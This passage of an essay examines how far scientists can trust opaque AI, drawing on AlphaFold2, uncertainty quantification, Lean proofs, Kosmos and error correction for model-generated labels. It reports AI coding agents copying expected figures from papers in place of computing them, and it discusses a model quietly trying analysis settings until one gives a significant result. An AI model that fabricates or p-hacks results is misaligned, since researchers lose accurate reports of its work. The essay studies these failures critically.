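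Traditional instruments fit this view because somebody understands them. A biologist who cannot explain how her microscope works can trust its designers, who can take responsibility for it. According to Koskinen, nobody can take full, informed responsibility for the results of an opaque neural network, because even its developers do not know why it classifies an image as it does. This includes responsibility for value judgements. For example, a labelling system may be quick or slow to call a borderline speech hostile, and other scientists need to know that someone has made this choice acceptably.

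Koskinen grants that Durán and Formanek accurately describe how scientists use opaque systems, but she objects that they leave out responsibility and do not distinguish trust from reliance. To show how strange these systems' errors can be, she cites an experiment in which Tom Brown and colleagues designed a small colourful patch that made image classifiers report a toaster, whatever else was in the picture. A scientist would notice if a classifier called a seagull a toaster, but might miss an equally serious error that looked less absurd. Koskinen does not object to using opaque AI to suggest hypotheses if scientists then test them by other means.

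Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies that people can take responsibility for things they do not fully understand. Parents are usually liable for damage their three-year-old causes, although they do not know what goes on in the child's brain. Scientists do not fully understand their own minds either, so by Koskinen's standard they could not answer for their own conclusions. Peters thinks it is enough if developers can design, monitor and control a system so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. He also worries that Koskinen's view would let developers disclaim responsibility for a product on the grounds that it is opaque.

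Koskinen responded in 2024 that someone must be able to explain, on request, the basis of a classification and the criteria behind individual cases. She added that developers can be morally, and sometimes legally, responsible for a tool without being able to take informed responsibility for its conclusions. Peters answers in *Living with Uncertainty* with the example of a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. The neuroradiologist can point to the plaques she saw, her training and her record of accuracy, but she cannot prove that nothing else influenced her. Explanation software can also highlight the parts of an image that most affected a classifier's output, and developers can test the explanation by masking those parts and checking whether performance falls.

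Peters thinks reliability alone is not enough. He also wants developers to work with scientists, monitor their systems and provide explanations that are sufficiently faithful to what the systems do. He thinks trust comes in degrees, so research that uses opaque AI may deserve somewhat less trust than research by people alone.

Peters is right that full understanding is too strict a condition, since nobody meets it. But his solution suits a purpose-built medical classifier better than a general language model. The company behind a language model has neither seen the political scientist's codebook nor tested the model on her speeches, so it cannot vouch for her labels. She is better placed to do so because, although she cannot explain why the model labelled a particular speech hostile, she can answer for how she chose the prompt, drew the sample of expert labels and measured the error rate.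 This falls short of what Koskinen asks for, but it gives other scientists someone to question and evidence to check.

### What the tests of AlphaFold2 established

Ortmann (2025) argues in *Of Opaque Oracles* that scientists need trustworthy people to test an opaque system, but do not need anyone who understands all of its workings. His example is AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind neural network that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Nobody can fully explain how the network reaches a prediction, but independent researchers have carefully measured its accuracy.

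They did so in CASP, a contest held every two years. The organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published. Competitors predict the shapes without seeing the answers, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental results. The main score, which runs from 0 to 100, averages the percentages of amino acids that a prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). Researchers regarded 90 as equivalent to experimental accuracy, and AlphaFold2 was the first system to reach it, as even the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project, a blog critical of AI, acknowledges. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), written by the system's developers, reports that its median error in the position of a protein's backbone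 was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method.

A user who knows only that a model is accurate on average cannot tell whether a particular prediction is correct. Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) make this objection about medicine in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*. They argue that a doctor who cannot check whether a usually reliable system has failed for a particular patient is partly lucky when it is right, and so lacks knowledge when the stakes are high. AlphaFold2 partly meets this objection by giving each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100. Researchers can compare both the predictions and the scores with experimental results, and can treat low-scoring regions with caution.

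Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions with experimental data and found that even some with very high confidence scores were wrong in places. They recommended treating predictions as hypotheses. In a survey by Hill and Stein that the Genuine Intelligence Project cites, only 6 percent of structural biologists said they usually or always trust AlphaFold's results. But Zakharova (2024) observes in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* that researchers take most of the predictions at face value in further modelling, for example in drug discovery, and that experiments come much later.

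AlphaFold2 is good evidence that scientists can sometimes reasonably rely on an opaque network. How far the example extends to language models depends on the task. AlphaFold2 always predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. Laboratories can measure that shape independently, and everyone agrees on how to calculate the error. A general language model may label speeches for one researcher and choose a regression model for another, and no contest has tested it on either researcher's data. Its stated confidence may not match its actual accuracy.

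A researcher can make labelling more like AlphaFold2's task. She can fix the model version, the prompt and the collection of speeches, have experts label a random sample without seeing the model's answers, and check whether the model makes fewer errors when it is more confident. The experts' labels will still be a less secure standard than a measured protein structure, because experts may disagree about what counts as hostile. An agent that designs a new analysis and draws a conclusion is much harder to test. Its task changes with every dataset, and researchers would not need the analysis if they already knew the correct answer.

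### Error bars for simulations and neural networks

Scientists who use simulations decide how far to rely on them through verification, validation and uncertainty quantification. The US National Academies describe uncertainty quantification as working out how various sources of error contribute to uncertainty about a prediction. In *When we can trust computers (and when we can't)* (2021), Peter Coveney and Roger Highfield call these techniques essential for trust in computer-generated findings, along with access to the code and data. They think computer models work best for relatively simple systems whose theory scientists understand well.

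*How Science Works* (Highfield, 2026) describes how Coveney's team examined CovidSim, the Imperial College London epidemic simulation that influenced the British government's response to COVID-19 in 2020. CovidSim had 940 parameters, or numerical inputs. The team chose 60, gave each a range of plausible values, and ran the simulation thousands of times with different combinations. Only 19 parameters had much effect, and three accounted for between half and two-thirds of the variation in predicted deaths: the time before an infected person becomes infectious, the effectiveness of social distancing, and the delay before a suspected case isolates.

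In one scenario, the average death toll across all runs was almost double that of the single run in Imperial's best-known report. Some unlikely outcomes were five to six times higher. Readers could not have known this from the single result. The team could choose plausible ranges for the parameters because each one stands for something in the world. This is not true of a neural network's weights, and there are far too many of them to try every combination.

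In October 2026, Edeling and Coveney (2026), in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, proposed a way around this problem. Training leaves a network with one set of weights, but slightly different weights might fit the training data about as well and give different predictions for new cases. Edeling and Coveney look for the few directions, meaning combinations of changes to the weights, in which the fit worsens most sharply. They assume that plausible weights form a bell curve around the trained ones. The variance of the curve in direction *j* is

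σⱼ² = 1 / (βλⱼ + 1/σ₀²)

Here λⱼ measures how sharply the fit worsens in that direction, β sets how much the data count, and σ₀² is the variance assumed before seeing the data. The variance is smaller when the fit worsens more sharply, because the data leave less room for different weights. The program then draws many sets of weights from the curve, makes a prediction with each, and uses the spread of the predictions as the error bar.

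The choice of β makes a large difference. In standard Bayesian statistics, β grows with the number of training examples, so the error bars shrink as data accumulate. Edeling and Coveney found that this made the network overconfident when they kept only a few directions. They therefore use a β that does not grow with the data, and add directions until the 90 percent intervals contain at least 90 percent of held-out measurements. They acknowledge that the result is not the standard Bayesian quantity. Its justification depends on whether the intervals contain the right share of new results.

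They tested the method on 1,030 samples of concrete, using a network with about a million weights to predict the strength of each mixture. Their version needed only three directions to reach the target of covering 90 percent of the held-out measurements. The standard version covered only about 60 percent after 50 directions. The result is encouraging, but they used the same 100 or so held-out measurements to decide when to stop adding directions. The 90 percent coverage is therefore partly a product of this tuning, and a fresh set of samples would be a better test.

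Their third example is closer to a language model. The network has 1.6 million weights and writes the formulas of molecules one symbol at a time. With the weights unchanged, 8,692 of 10,000 formulas were chemically valid. When they varied the weights in one, two and three directions with their preferred β, the number fell to 6,863, 5,279 and 4,435. With the standard β, it stayed near 8,700. Edeling and Coveney describe this as a sensitivity study. They did not expect better predictions, because the network's probabilities for the next symbol were already reasonably accurate. The experiment shows that the calculation is possible for such a network, but not that it produces useful error bars for generated text.

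Edeling and Coveney leave fine-tuned language models, which developers have trained further for a particular purpose, to future work. They note that a related method, Laplace-LoRA, has already made the probabilities of such models more accurate. Both methods require access to the weights, so researchers cannot apply them to closed models. Edeling and Coveney's calculation also uses a sample of the training data, which even the makers of open-weight models often keep secret. It explores only small changes around one trained network, although a network trained separately on the same data might give quite different answers.

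Another common method is to train several networks and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. In work on the forces between atoms, Farris, Telari and colleagues (2025) found that such groups can be overconfident where training data are scarce (*Bayesian Neural Networks versus deep ensembles for uncertainty quantification*). A scientist studying something new is especially likely to be short of training data.

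The weights are also only one source of uncertainty. *Uncertainty quantification for deep learning*, a survey of the field by van Leeuwen, Chiu and Yang, also lists errors in the input data, the choice of training and testing data, and imperfections in the model. It finds that existing methods often cover only some of these sources and treat them inconsistently. For the political scientist, the wording of the prompt and the ambiguity of the codebook add further uncertainty. If every slightly altered version of a model mistakes sarcasm for praise, the versions will agree and the error bar will be narrow, even though the answer is wrong.

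## The case for trusting the code rather than the model

A researcher who never uses a model's own answer as evidence doesn't need error bars for the model's weights. She can instead ask the model for a script, a file of commands for ordinary statistical software. The software then calculates the numbers, and they would be the same if a graduate student had typed the same commands. Anyone with the data can read the script, change it and run it again. On this view, the hidden computation that produced the script matters no more than what the student was thinking.

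Even some critics of language models, including Bender, Bergstrom and West, accept part of the argument for trusting the code. The argument requires that the script and the data fully determine the numbers, which is nearly true. It also requires that a reader can tell from the script whether the numbers answer the research question, which is often false.

### A short script, line by line

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a phone call after discharge keeps patients from returning within 30 days. It has records of 4,000 patients, and a model writes this script, simplified here:

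```
data = read("discharges.csv")
data = data[data.age < 120]       # clean
data = data[data.stay <= 30]      # exclude long stays
fit  = logistic("readmitted ~ (call == 1) + age + sex", data)
print(fit)                        # report
```

The second line removes impossible ages, such as the 999 that clerks typed when they didn't know a patient's age. The third removes patients who stayed in hospital more than 30 days. The fourth estimates how the odds of readmission differ between patients who got a call and those who didn't, adjusting for age and sex. The last prints the result: patients who got a call were less likely to be readmitted (p = 0.03).

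A reader of these five lines can count the patients that each line removes, delete the exclusion to see whether the result holds, or add the patients' diagnoses to the regression. If the third line mistakenly kept the long stays and dropped the short ones, she could find the error, though how often readers do so is a separate question.

But the model may have tried limits of 14, 21 and 60 days before settling on 30. The final script would look the same whether 30 was the first choice or the only one that gave a significant result. A complete log of the session would contain the earlier attempts, but someone would have to save it and someone else would have to read it.

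The comment "exclude long stays" also gives no reason for the exclusion. These patients may have gone to nursing homes, where nobody phones them. Or they may be the sickest patients, whom the calls do not help, in which case excluding them would make the calls look more useful than they are.

The worst problem may be the expression `call == 1`. Suppose the hospital records 1 when a nurse scheduled a call but the patient never answered, and 2 when the patient answered. The script would then compare patients who missed their call with everyone else. It would run without a warning and give the same wrong answer every time. Only someone who works at the hospital or has its codebook could see the mistake.

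### Proofs that a computer can check

A checking program can let mathematicians accept a proof without trusting the person or model that wrote it. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers do the checking because there are too many steps for people. Lean is the most popular program for this among mathematicians. A person or a model writes the theorem and its proof as code, and a small program at Lean's core, called the kernel, accepts or rejects the proof. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), adds in the talk *Lean* that other programs can check the same proofs independently. Mathematicians still have to trust the checking software, in which programmers have found at least one serious bug.

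Scientists don't have to read a formal proof either. According to Hales, people needed about 20 work-years to write a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. That proof has about 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. AI had generated 13 million lines for it in 11 days. At ten seconds a line, a person would need more than four years without a break to read them all.

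On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 mathematical problems. Its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, mentions summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of them. About 45 percent of the papers came with some Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. A day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two used.

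None of the three had Lean code. Since they share a single error, they are weak evidence that the unchecked papers are worse in general. But Lean's kernel does catch slips like a wrong sign in a proof step. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted another 14 proofs that needed repairs, which they consider normal for new mathematics.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what the paper's author intended. Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. Xena gives a short Lean version that looks right but uses natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, that version is false. Lean accepts it as a properly written statement, although it would reject any attempted proof.

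It is harder to notice when Lean code proves a true theorem that is not the one in the paper. Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's release that came with Lean code, Xena found about 38 whose code did not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary, so Lean has not confirmed the main result. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more. Xena sees no reason to expect that the other Lean statements are wrong, but notes that in many cases nobody has systematically compared them with the papers.

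### Why data analysis has no such checker

A checker could confirm that the software had fitted the regression in the hospital's script correctly, but the hospital wants to know whether the calls prevent readmissions. That depends on facts that are not in the file, such as what the nurses meant by 1 and whether they mostly phoned patients who were already recovering well. In mathematics, people still have to match a formal statement to its intended meaning, and data analysis consists mostly of that kind of matching.

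Software developers have a partial substitute for a proof checker, because they can write tests of what a program should do. In the summary of a 2026 conference talk, Sara Altman and Simon Couch of Posit, which makes data analysis tools, say that a coding agent can write tests for its code and use the results to improve it, but that it is often unclear whether an analysis has gone well. They add that AI developers optimise leading models to finish tasks, while a good analyst has to stop when something looks odd.

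A researcher can still test part of an analysis. For example, she can invent records for 4,000 patients for whom the call reduces the odds of readmission by 20 percent, run the script on them, and see whether it recovers that figure. This could expose a mistake in the regression but not the misreading of 1, because she would build the same misreading into the invented records.

### Kosmos and its linked code

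Kosmos is built largely on the idea that code makes an analysis trustworthy. In an average run, it writes 42,000 lines of code across 166 data-analysis sessions, and its reports cite the resulting notebooks, files that hold code together with its output. Mitchener and colleagues had scientists check 102 statements without showing them the code or papers behind the statements. The scientists marked a statement as supported if their own analysis or literature search agreed with it, and refuted if they got a different result.

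They supported 79.4 percent of the statements. The counts below are inferred from the published percentages, and the intervals are calculated from those counts.

| Type of statement | Supported | Share | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 74–92% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 64–92% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 36–77% |
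| All statements | 81 of 102 | 79.4% | 71–86% |

These intervals understate the uncertainty because they treat the statements as a random sample, when they actually came from three reports that the system's developers considered representative.

Suppose a scientist plans her next project around five statements from a Kosmos report. If each has a 79.4 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all five are right is 0.794⁵, or about 32 percent. At the lower and upper ends of the interval, it would be about 18 and 47 percent. Errors within a report are probably not independent, since several statements may depend on the same cleaned dataset. In that case, all five would be right more than 32 percent of the time, but a report with one error would be more likely to contain others.

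About one in seven of the data-analysis statements failed, although each had code behind it. Readers can follow a link to a notebook to see where a number came from, but they still have to judge whether the calculation was appropriate. They cannot tell from the ratings how often the code was at fault, because a rater could also have reached a different result by making a different but equally defensible choice.

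One of the system's showcase analyses illustrates how a conclusion can go beyond correct calculations. Kosmos analyzed chemical measurements from the brains of cooled and uncooled mice. For the 15 most important substances, its estimates of how much the levels changed were almost identical to those of the original researchers. Kosmos concluded that the cooled brains were recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. It also concluded that they were not making more nucleotides from scratch, because it found no strong correlations with the raw materials. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that this second conclusion cannot be definitive. The data recorded how much of each substance was present at one moment, and settling the question would require measuring how fast the brains were making nucleotides.

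### An independent test in radiation biology

In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) tested three hypotheses that Kosmos had proposed about how cells and patients respond to radiation. They rebuilt each analysis and compared the result with chance. If Kosmos claimed that certain genes predicted an outcome, they checked how often randomly chosen genes predicted it equally well. They judged one finding well supported, one uncertain and one false.

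The hypothesis called false is better described as unsupported. It was that cells with more active DNA-repair genes would respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a protein that helps protect against cancer. Across four cell lines (populations of laboratory-grown cells), the correlation was −0.40, opposite to the prediction, and about 76 percent of random five-gene sets gave a correlation at least as strong. With only four cell lines, even a perfect correlation would have had a p-value of about 0.08, so these data could neither establish the hypothesis nor rule it out.

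The uncertain finding was a set of 12 genes that Kosmos proposed for predicting whether prostate cancer would return after treatment. In 248 patients, the set ranked pairs of patients correctly about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Fewer than 2 percent of random 12-gene sets did as well, but about 37 percent matched it on a second measure, the size of the difference in risk. Many groups of genes reflect how fast a tumour is growing, so a random set can look like a real finding.

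The supported finding was that the activity of a gene called CDO1 predicts how strongly breast cancer cells switch on a group of other genes after radiation. The correlation across 16 cell lines was 0.70, and only 39 of 10,000 random genes had a correlation as strong. Kosmos had proposed a second gene, OGT, as part of the same hypothesis, but about a third of random genes did as well as OGT, so the tally of one success in three leaves out a failure.

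Even the CDO1 result is weaker than it looks. The comparison would be strong evidence if Kosmos had selected the gene in advance, but if it searched through thousands of genes first, it was bound to find some in the top 0.4 percent. Nusrat and Nusrat also tested the hypothesis on the same data Kosmos had used, and they say new data would be better.

Rerunning the original code would not have exposed these weaknesses, because it would only have repeated the same correlations. Nusrat and Nusrat found them by writing an additional test. To judge whether a script supports a claim, a reader has to consider the analyses it leaves out as well as the ones it runs.

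### Reproducing published studies with the original code

Published research allows a larger test of what code can do, because it provides known results to compare with. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) introduces SocSci-Repro-Bench, a set of 221 tasks from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. A typical task is to report one coefficient from a table. The researchers ran each paper's code three times and kept only results that matched the published ones every time. They also included ten tasks that were impossible because data or code were missing. Because the other results were all known to reproduce, the benchmark measures how well agents can run working code, not how much of social science is reproducible.

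Claude Code completed 93.4 percent of the tasks correctly, and Codex 62.1 percent. Claude Code got every task right in 78.0 percent of the papers, and Codex in 35.8 percent. Codex produced no answer for 17.8 percent of the tasks, often because a software package was missing or the code referred to a folder on the original author's computer. Such failures are obvious, but more worryingly, about a quarter of the answers Codex did produce were wrong.

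When the agents had only the data and code, both recognised all ten impossible tasks. When they also had the published paper, Claude Code got 63.3 percent of them right and Codex 90.0 percent, because the agents tended to copy the expected number from the paper. In *Evaluating AI Coding Agents in Social Science Reproducibility*, an earlier version of the study, the researchers gave the agents the paper and also told them to explore defensible alternatives and choose the results closest to the published ones. Claude Code then got 70.0 percent right and Codex 60.0 percent, so the instruction seems to have made only Codex worse. Ten tasks are too few for firm conclusions about either agent.

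These made-up results are a good reason to trust the code and ignore what the agent reports. If the agent copied a number from a paper, a reader who looks for the line of code that calculated it will find nothing, or will find the number typed into the script. Software can do part of this search.

### Reproducing them without it

In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) ran such a search in a harder experiment. They hid the original code for 48 economics and political science papers that other researchers had already reproduced. A language model extracted a description of the methods from each paper and removed the numbers from its tables. Agents received the description, the blank tables and the data, and had to write new code to fill in the tables. In early trials that left the results visible, agents often copied them.

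Across seven combinations of model and agent software, between 78 and 91 percent of the new coefficients had the same sign as the originals. Always guessing "positive" would have matched the sign of 68 percent. More than 80 percent of the best agent's coefficients fell within the original 95 percent confidence intervals, and 43 percent were within 2 percent of the published value. These figures exclude coefficients that an agent failed to produce, which were about a fifth of the total for the best agent.

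Kohler and colleagues also repeated the exercise for 20 papers. The overall quality of most tables stayed about the same, but roughly half of the individual coefficients differed by a statistically meaningful amount between runs.

Discrepancies arose most often because a paper left out or misdescribed something that the original code did. The agents' mistakes were the second most common cause, and missing data caused others. Another AI agent assigned these causes, so the exact shares are uncertain. For example, one paper did not explain how its data recorded party membership, and Claude Code assumed that 100 meant Democrat when the correct code was 200. For another paper, Claude Code counted the answers A1 and A2 as support for the Democrats, when A4 and A5 indicated support. In both cases, a different agent chose correctly from the same incomplete description.

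These are real examples of the same problem as the hospital's misread phone calls. Kohler and colleagues could identify them because they had the original code for comparison, which a researcher with a new dataset would not have. The stronger models released since these experiments will probably make fewer mistakes of their own. But if nobody wrote down a coding decision, a model can only infer it from the data, guess, or try several possibilities until one matches the expected result. In a new study, that last approach would amount to p-hacking.

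Kohler and colleagues conclude that code should be the authoritative record of what researchers did, while the paper explains why. The earlier experiment, in which agents matched all 72 coefficients when they had the original code and almost none without it, supports treating code as the record. Explaining why is harder when a model made the choices. A researcher who publishes the model's script has to supply the reasons herself, and she can do so honestly only if she has checked the exclusions and what the variables mean.

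The proposal also works less well when the script itself calls a language model. Suppose a political scientist publishes code that sends 50,000 speeches to a model for labeling and then runs a regression on the labels. Readers can see the prompt, the model version and every step of the regression, but not how many labels are wrong or whether errors are more common for one party than for another. To find out, someone has to compare a sample of the labels with those of human experts.

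## The case for treating model output as an imperfect measurement

Once experts have labelled such a sample, the political scientist can use it to decide whether the model is good enough, and also to estimate how far the model's errors have shifted her result and subtract that shift. Similarly, a chemist who learns that her scale reads two grams too heavy can subtract two grams from each reading without knowing what is wrong with the scale. On this view, a language model's opacity does no harm in labelling, provided that someone measures the model's errors on a random sample and corrects the estimate for them.

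Computational reliabilism requires a model that is usually right, whereas a correction based on expert labels can work even when the model is usually wrong, though such a model saves little expert labour. The correction depends less on the model's accuracy than on the quality of the labels and how the researcher chose the texts for the experts to read.

### Why high accuracy is not enough

Suppose two parties gave 25,000 speeches each, and 25 percent of each party's speeches were hostile to immigration. A model finds every hostile speech, but it also wrongly marks as hostile 10 percent of the first party's non-hostile speeches and 2 percent of the second party's. Perhaps the first party's rate is higher because its members often quote insults to condemn them.

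The model's labels give the first party a rate of 25 + 0.10 × 75 = 32.5 percent and the second a rate of 25 + 0.02 × 75 = 26.5 percent. The model labels 95.5 percent of the speeches correctly, yet its labels show a 6-point gap between the parties when the true rate is 25 percent for both. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gap runs from about 5.2 to 6.8 points, so the false difference looks highly statistically significant. Labelling more speeches would narrow the interval but would not remove the error.

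A model that wrongly marked 6 percent of the other speeches in both parties would also be 95.5 percent accurate, but its labels would show no gap. So the researcher cannot tell from the accuracy figure whether her comparison is sound. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, state the general rule that when a regression uses the model's label as the outcome, the bias in the coefficient equals the coefficient she would get by using the model's error as the outcome instead. In her case, the average error is 7.5 points for one party and 1.5 for the other, and this difference accounts for the whole gap.

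*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) reports a simulation in which labels with 90 percent accuracy produced 95 percent confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40 percent of the time. Ludwig and colleagues found a similar problem in real data. They had five OpenAI models label 2019 financial headlines as good, bad or neutral news for a company, using nine prompts with each model, then related the labels to the company's later stock returns. The size of the estimated relationship, and sometimes its direction, depended on the model and prompt.

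### Correcting an average

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a general method of correction, called prediction-powered inference, in 2023. For an average, it takes one line:

corrected average = average of *f* over *N* texts + average of (*Y* − *f*) over *n* texts

Here *f* is the model's label and *Y* is the expert label, with 1 for hostile and 0 for not hostile. The first average covers the *N* speeches that only the model has labelled. The second covers the *n* randomly chosen speeches that both have labelled, and it estimates how far the model's labels are off on average. The variance of the result, which determines its margin of error, is

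var(*f*)/*N* + var(*Y* − *f*)/*n*

Suppose the model marks 30 percent of 10,000 speeches as hostile. Experts label another 500 and find 40 false positives (8 percent of the sample) and 10 false negatives (2 percent). The average of *Y* − *f*, the expert label minus the model's label, is then 2 − 8 = −6 percentage points, and the corrected rate is 30 − 6 = 24 percent.

For the margin of error, var(*f*) is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21, and var(*Y* − *f*) is 0.10 − 0.06² = 0.0964. The total variance is 0.21/10,000 + 0.0964/500, or about 0.000214. Its square root is 0.0146, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95 percent margin of 2.9 points.

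| Method | Estimated share of hostile speeches | 95 percent margin |
|---|---|---|
| Model labels alone | 30% | ±0.9 points |
| Expert labels alone | 25% | ±3.8 points |
| Corrected | 24% | ±2.9 points |

The model's labels alone give the narrowest margin of error, but their estimate is probably wrong. The corrected estimate is more precise than the one from the experts' labels alone, and the experts would need to label about 880 speeches to match its margin. It is also one percentage point lower than the experts' estimate. The model marked 31 percent of the experts' sample as hostile but only 30 percent of the larger collection, which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly too many hostile speeches.

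Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 500 expert labels. If the model labelled a million more speeches, the margin would fall only from 2.9 to 2.7 points. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the corrected average is unbiased at any sample size, so a small sample makes the answer less precise without pushing it in a particular direction. It also shows that the researcher doesn't have to model the two kinds of error separately.

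A poor model can make the original method less precise than expert labels alone, which would happen in this example if the model were wrong about roughly one speech in five. *PPI++* (2023) solves most of this problem by multiplying the model's labels by a number, λ, that the software chooses from the data. Setting λ to 0 uses only the expert labels, and setting it to 1 gives the original correction. Here the best value is about 0.68, which gives an estimate of 24.3 percent with a margin of 2.5 points. According to *PPI++*, this tuning is essentially never worse than either alternative.

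A researcher can also gain precision by keeping the model's probabilities rather than only its labels. A speech with a 51 percent probability of being hostile gets the same "hostile" label as one with a 99 percent probability. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that keeping the full set of probabilities can materially change how efficiently a corrected regression uses its data.

### Correcting a regression

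Researchers usually want to know how labels vary with something else, such as a speaker's party. Ludwig and colleagues describe a simple correction that uses two regressions. The first relates the model's labels to party, and the second relates the model's errors to party using only the speeches that experts have labelled. The researcher then subtracts the second coefficient from the first.

If experts labelled 500 speeches from each party in the earlier example, the second regression would show a difference in errors of about 6 points. Subtracting that difference would leave a gap of about zero, with a margin of 2.7 points, compared with 5.4 points using expert labels alone. The gain in precision is larger than in the example of the average because this model makes fewer errors.

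Egami and colleagues developed a more flexible method called design-based supervised learning. Experts label some of the texts, and the researcher must know each text's chance of being in that group. A second statistical model then learns to predict the expert label from the language model's label and other facts, such as the speaker's party. Each text receives an adjusted score:

adjusted score = *g* + (*R*/π) × (*Y* − *g*)

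Here *g* is the prediction, *R* is 1 if experts labelled the text and 0 if they did not, and π is the chance that they would label it. For a text without an expert label, the adjusted score is the prediction. For a text with one, the formula multiplies the prediction's error by 1/π, because each labelled text also represents similar texts that experts did not label.

Suppose a model predicts 0.8 for each of 1,000 speeches, but only 70 percent are hostile. Experts label a random 5 percent of the speeches, so the difference between each label and the prediction is multiplied by 20. The 950 speeches they don't read score 0.8 each, for a total of 760. Of the 50 they do read, the 35 hostile ones score 0.8 + 20 × 0.2 = 4.8 each, and the other 15 score 0.8 − 20 × 0.8 = −15.2 each. The total is 760 + 168 − 228 = 700, which gives the correct average of 0.70. A score of −15.2 means nothing for a single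 speech, but the researcher can use the scores as the outcome in her regression.

The method splits the texts into groups and predicts the labels for each group with a model trained on the others, which keeps the predictions independent of the labels that correct them. The guarantee holds for large samples even if the predictions are badly wrong, but it requires every text to have a known chance above zero of being sent to the experts. The chances need not be equal, so a researcher can send the experts a larger share of a small party's speeches and use the formula to adjust for the difference.

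Egami and colleagues tested the method on 17 collections of texts, using 100 expert labels for each. In one collection, an open model called Flan-UL2 identified misinformation with 77.6 percent accuracy. Confidence intervals based on its labels alone contained the true share of misinformation in 0.6 percent of trials, compared with 96.2 percent after correction. The typical error of the corrected estimate was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for expert labels alone. For hate speech, the model was only 35.9 percent accurate. The corrected intervals still contained the true share in 94.1 percent of trials, but the model barely improved the estimate, reducing the typical error from 3.7 points with expert labels alone to 3.6.

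The same reasoning allows a compromise on simulated survey respondents, which Bender's group regards as fabricated data. Ludwig and colleagues treat a model's answers as another imperfect measurement. A researcher may use them to make estimates from a small sample of real people more precise, but not to replace the people entirely.

### When the model has already seen the data

Ludwig and colleagues say that a researcher who uses a language model to measure something in a text needs a validation sample, a random set of texts labeled by the procedure she would use on all of them if she had the time and money. If she uses the model to predict an outcome, such as whether a bill will pass, they require that her test texts not overlap with the model's training data, a problem they call leakage.

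Instructing a language model to ignore information from its training data does not remove that information from the model. In a test for leakage, GPT-4o was given the first half of each description of 10,000 bills introduced in the US Congress between 1973 and 2016. It completed 344 of them word for word, and still completed 330 when told to ignore anything that happened after a bill's introduction. With 10,000 financial headlines, the same kind of instruction increased the number of exact completions from 60 to 73.

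GPT-4o also correctly predicted, for 91.2 percent of bills, whether the House of Representatives would pass them. That figure is weak evidence of leakage, because only 7.4 percent of the bills passed, so always guessing "no" would have been right 92.6 percent of the time. The exact completions are much stronger evidence. For a fair test of prediction, Ludwig and colleagues recommend using an open-weight model and texts published after its release. Confidential records that were never made public can also work.

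Leakage is less of a threat to labelling. If the model was trained on all 50,000 speeches, that includes the experts' sample, so its errors there still represent its errors elsewhere. Leakage becomes a problem when the expert labels are public, because the model may have memorised them. It would then make unusually few mistakes on the 500 labelled speeches, and the correction would be too small for the rest. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) treats it as a general condition that the predictions must not depend on the data under analysis. If that condition holds, poor predictions make the result less precise but not invalid. The simplest precaution is to have experts label a new random sample and keep the labels private until the model has finished.

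### How often uncorrected labels mislead

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Joachim Baumann and colleagues measured how often ordinary choices of model and prompt lead to a wrong conclusion. They collected 37 labelling tasks, such as deciding whether sentences in British party manifestos are economically left-wing or right-wing, from 21 datasets. Eighteen models labelled the texts with at least five prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts, such as Conservative and Labour manifestos. They ran every comparison once with human labels and again with each set of model labels, and checked whether the conclusions matched.

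GPT-4o's labels produced a significant difference in 26 percent of the comparisons where human labels showed none. Where human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32 percent of the time and reversed it 4 percent of the time. Averaging the two situations gives an overall error rate of 31 percent, the lowest of any model tested. The smallest models had error rates of about 50 percent, hardly better than the 53 percent for random labels.

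Higher accuracy helped, but on several tasks, some combinations of model and prompt scored above 0.93 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy and still led to the wrong conclusion more than half the time. Tasks on which human coders agreed closely were no less prone to wrong conclusions. The best warning sign was a p-value near 0.05, where error rates approached 70 percent.

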